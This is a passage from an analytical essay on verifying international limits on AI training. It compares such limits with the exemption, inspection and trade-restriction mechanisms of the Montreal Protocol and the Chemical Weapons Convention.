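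The MIRI draft relies more on trust. The agency it proposes would log who looked at a firm's data, protect the data against copying and keep information about declared runs confidential. But the agency would see all the training code, and if it found a violation, it would give every party enough information to judge the case. A wrongly accused firm could see its methods reach governments that support its competitors.

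The exemptions that spare the most commerce also require the most disclosure to check. To show that a training run stayed below a size limit, chips could in principle produce a single verified number. To show that a model is narrow, a firm has to let someone examine its data and test the model. A rule about how a model is used later requires records of what the model did, which may include customers' confidential requests.

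Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about secrecy. He notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If engineers develop inspection methods that protect private data, and states start with a limited system that they can expand, he expects the remaining problems to be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. The strongest nuclear monitoring systems have had no known major failures, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Baker considers rules on training with large numbers of specialized chips. Exemptions that depend on how narrow a model is or how it is used would be harder to check.

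He also recalls that early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors who spent most of their time on exempt AI training could similarly miss secret training.

Firms could disclose less by doing exempt training and serving customers in separate buildings. Training a large model requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while inference can run on small groups of chips. A site without those connections could therefore serve customers with little inspection. The separation would be imperfect because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, which an inference site could also do. Firms would also lose the ability to move chips between training and serving customers, which is valuable when chips are scarce.

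Domestic auditors would avoid some of these problems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. An American firm may give such access to Americans it trusts with its secrets, but China might not trust their findings.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), profitable chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays but also destroyed the ozone layer. It is a counterexample to the claim that states cannot restrict a profitable technology, which is sometimes made by people who doubt that AI limits are possible.

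Industry at first opposed limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more and few customers would choose them without regulation. In 1986 it supported an international limit. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a worldwide phaseout would create a market for the more expensive substitutes. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes became practical, governments moved to a complete phaseout by 1996.

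The Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and if no acceptable substitute was feasible. Governments applied, an expert panel assessed the applications, and the treaty's parties decided. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which were easy to recognize and released little gas. It ended in the mid-2010s, after manufacturers found other propellants.

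The test for exempting the pesticide methyl bromide was more generous. Farmers could keep using it if losing it would cause "significant market disruption" and they had no feasible alternative. For 2005, the year the ban took effect in rich countries, the United States obtained an exemption for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Exemptions shrank over the following decade, but the 2005 figure shows how large they can be when commercial loss is a reason for granting them. An AI exemption based on market disruption might cover most of the industry.

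The Montreal Protocol also has an unusual advantage in verification because air samples can reveal violations. In 2018 scientists reported from such samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The scientists detected the violation without entering a factory, so they exposed no trade secrets. Nobody can identify a forbidden training run from the air, even though large runs use a lot of electricity.

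The greatest difference is the quality of the substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, and DuPont could sell the coolant. Old or narrow models can replace frontier models for some customers, but the limit restricts exactly what a customer who wants the most capable model is buying. Leading AI firms also have much more than 2 percent of their revenue at stake. Amodei's call for rules that would bind his competitors resembles DuPont's position in 1986, when it accepted a limit on everyone but had not yet agreed to give up the product.

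### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bases its exemptions on purpose, and this works reasonably well. It bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must fit the stated purpose.

Lists of chemicals make this test practical. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, and only for research, medical or protective purposes. Phosgene, a weapon in the First World War, is now used to make plastics, so factories may produce it in large amounts. Governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes. Inspectors carry out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

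Chemical companies helped design these rules and allowed trial inspections at their plants. Profit gave the industry a reason to support the limit. The American industry association urged the Senate to ratify the treaty, warning that members would restrict trade with countries that stayed out, which put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk.

The inspectors already use something like Daley's filter. They can set their chemical analyzers to report only substances on the treaty's lists. Even so, American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

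The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test has also failed. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and later attacked civilians with chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals because cities use it to treat water. The attacks were illegal, but routine inspections of industry could not have prevented them. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has done so.

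Exemptions based on purpose work better for chemicals than they would for AI because learning to make better plastic does not bring a factory closer to making nerve gas. Sarin also has a fixed chemical definition, whereas the amount of computation needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. The two treaties show that states can limit profitable technologies, but both let industry keep most of its profits. The table compares the features that made this possible with those of AI training.

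| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers get what they want without the forbidden activity? | Yes, from substitute chemicals | Yes, since few want nerve agents | Partly, from old models and narrow systems |
| What do leading firms lose? | About 2 percent of revenue at DuPont | Very little | Much of their expected growth |
| Does the definition stay valid? | Yes, for listed chemicals | Mostly, though new agents appear | No, because algorithms improve |
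| Can outsiders check without seeing secrets? | Often, from air samples | Largely, with filtered instruments | Perhaps for size, but not yet for narrowness or use |
| Do countries lose trade by staying out? | Yes | Yes | They could, through restrictions on chips |

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be its easiest feature to copy. Scher and colleagues propose giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Since only a few companies make advanced chips, the threat of losing access to them could put more pressure on most countries than the threat of losing trade in CFCs did. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose firms design most of those chips, or on China, which is building its own supply.
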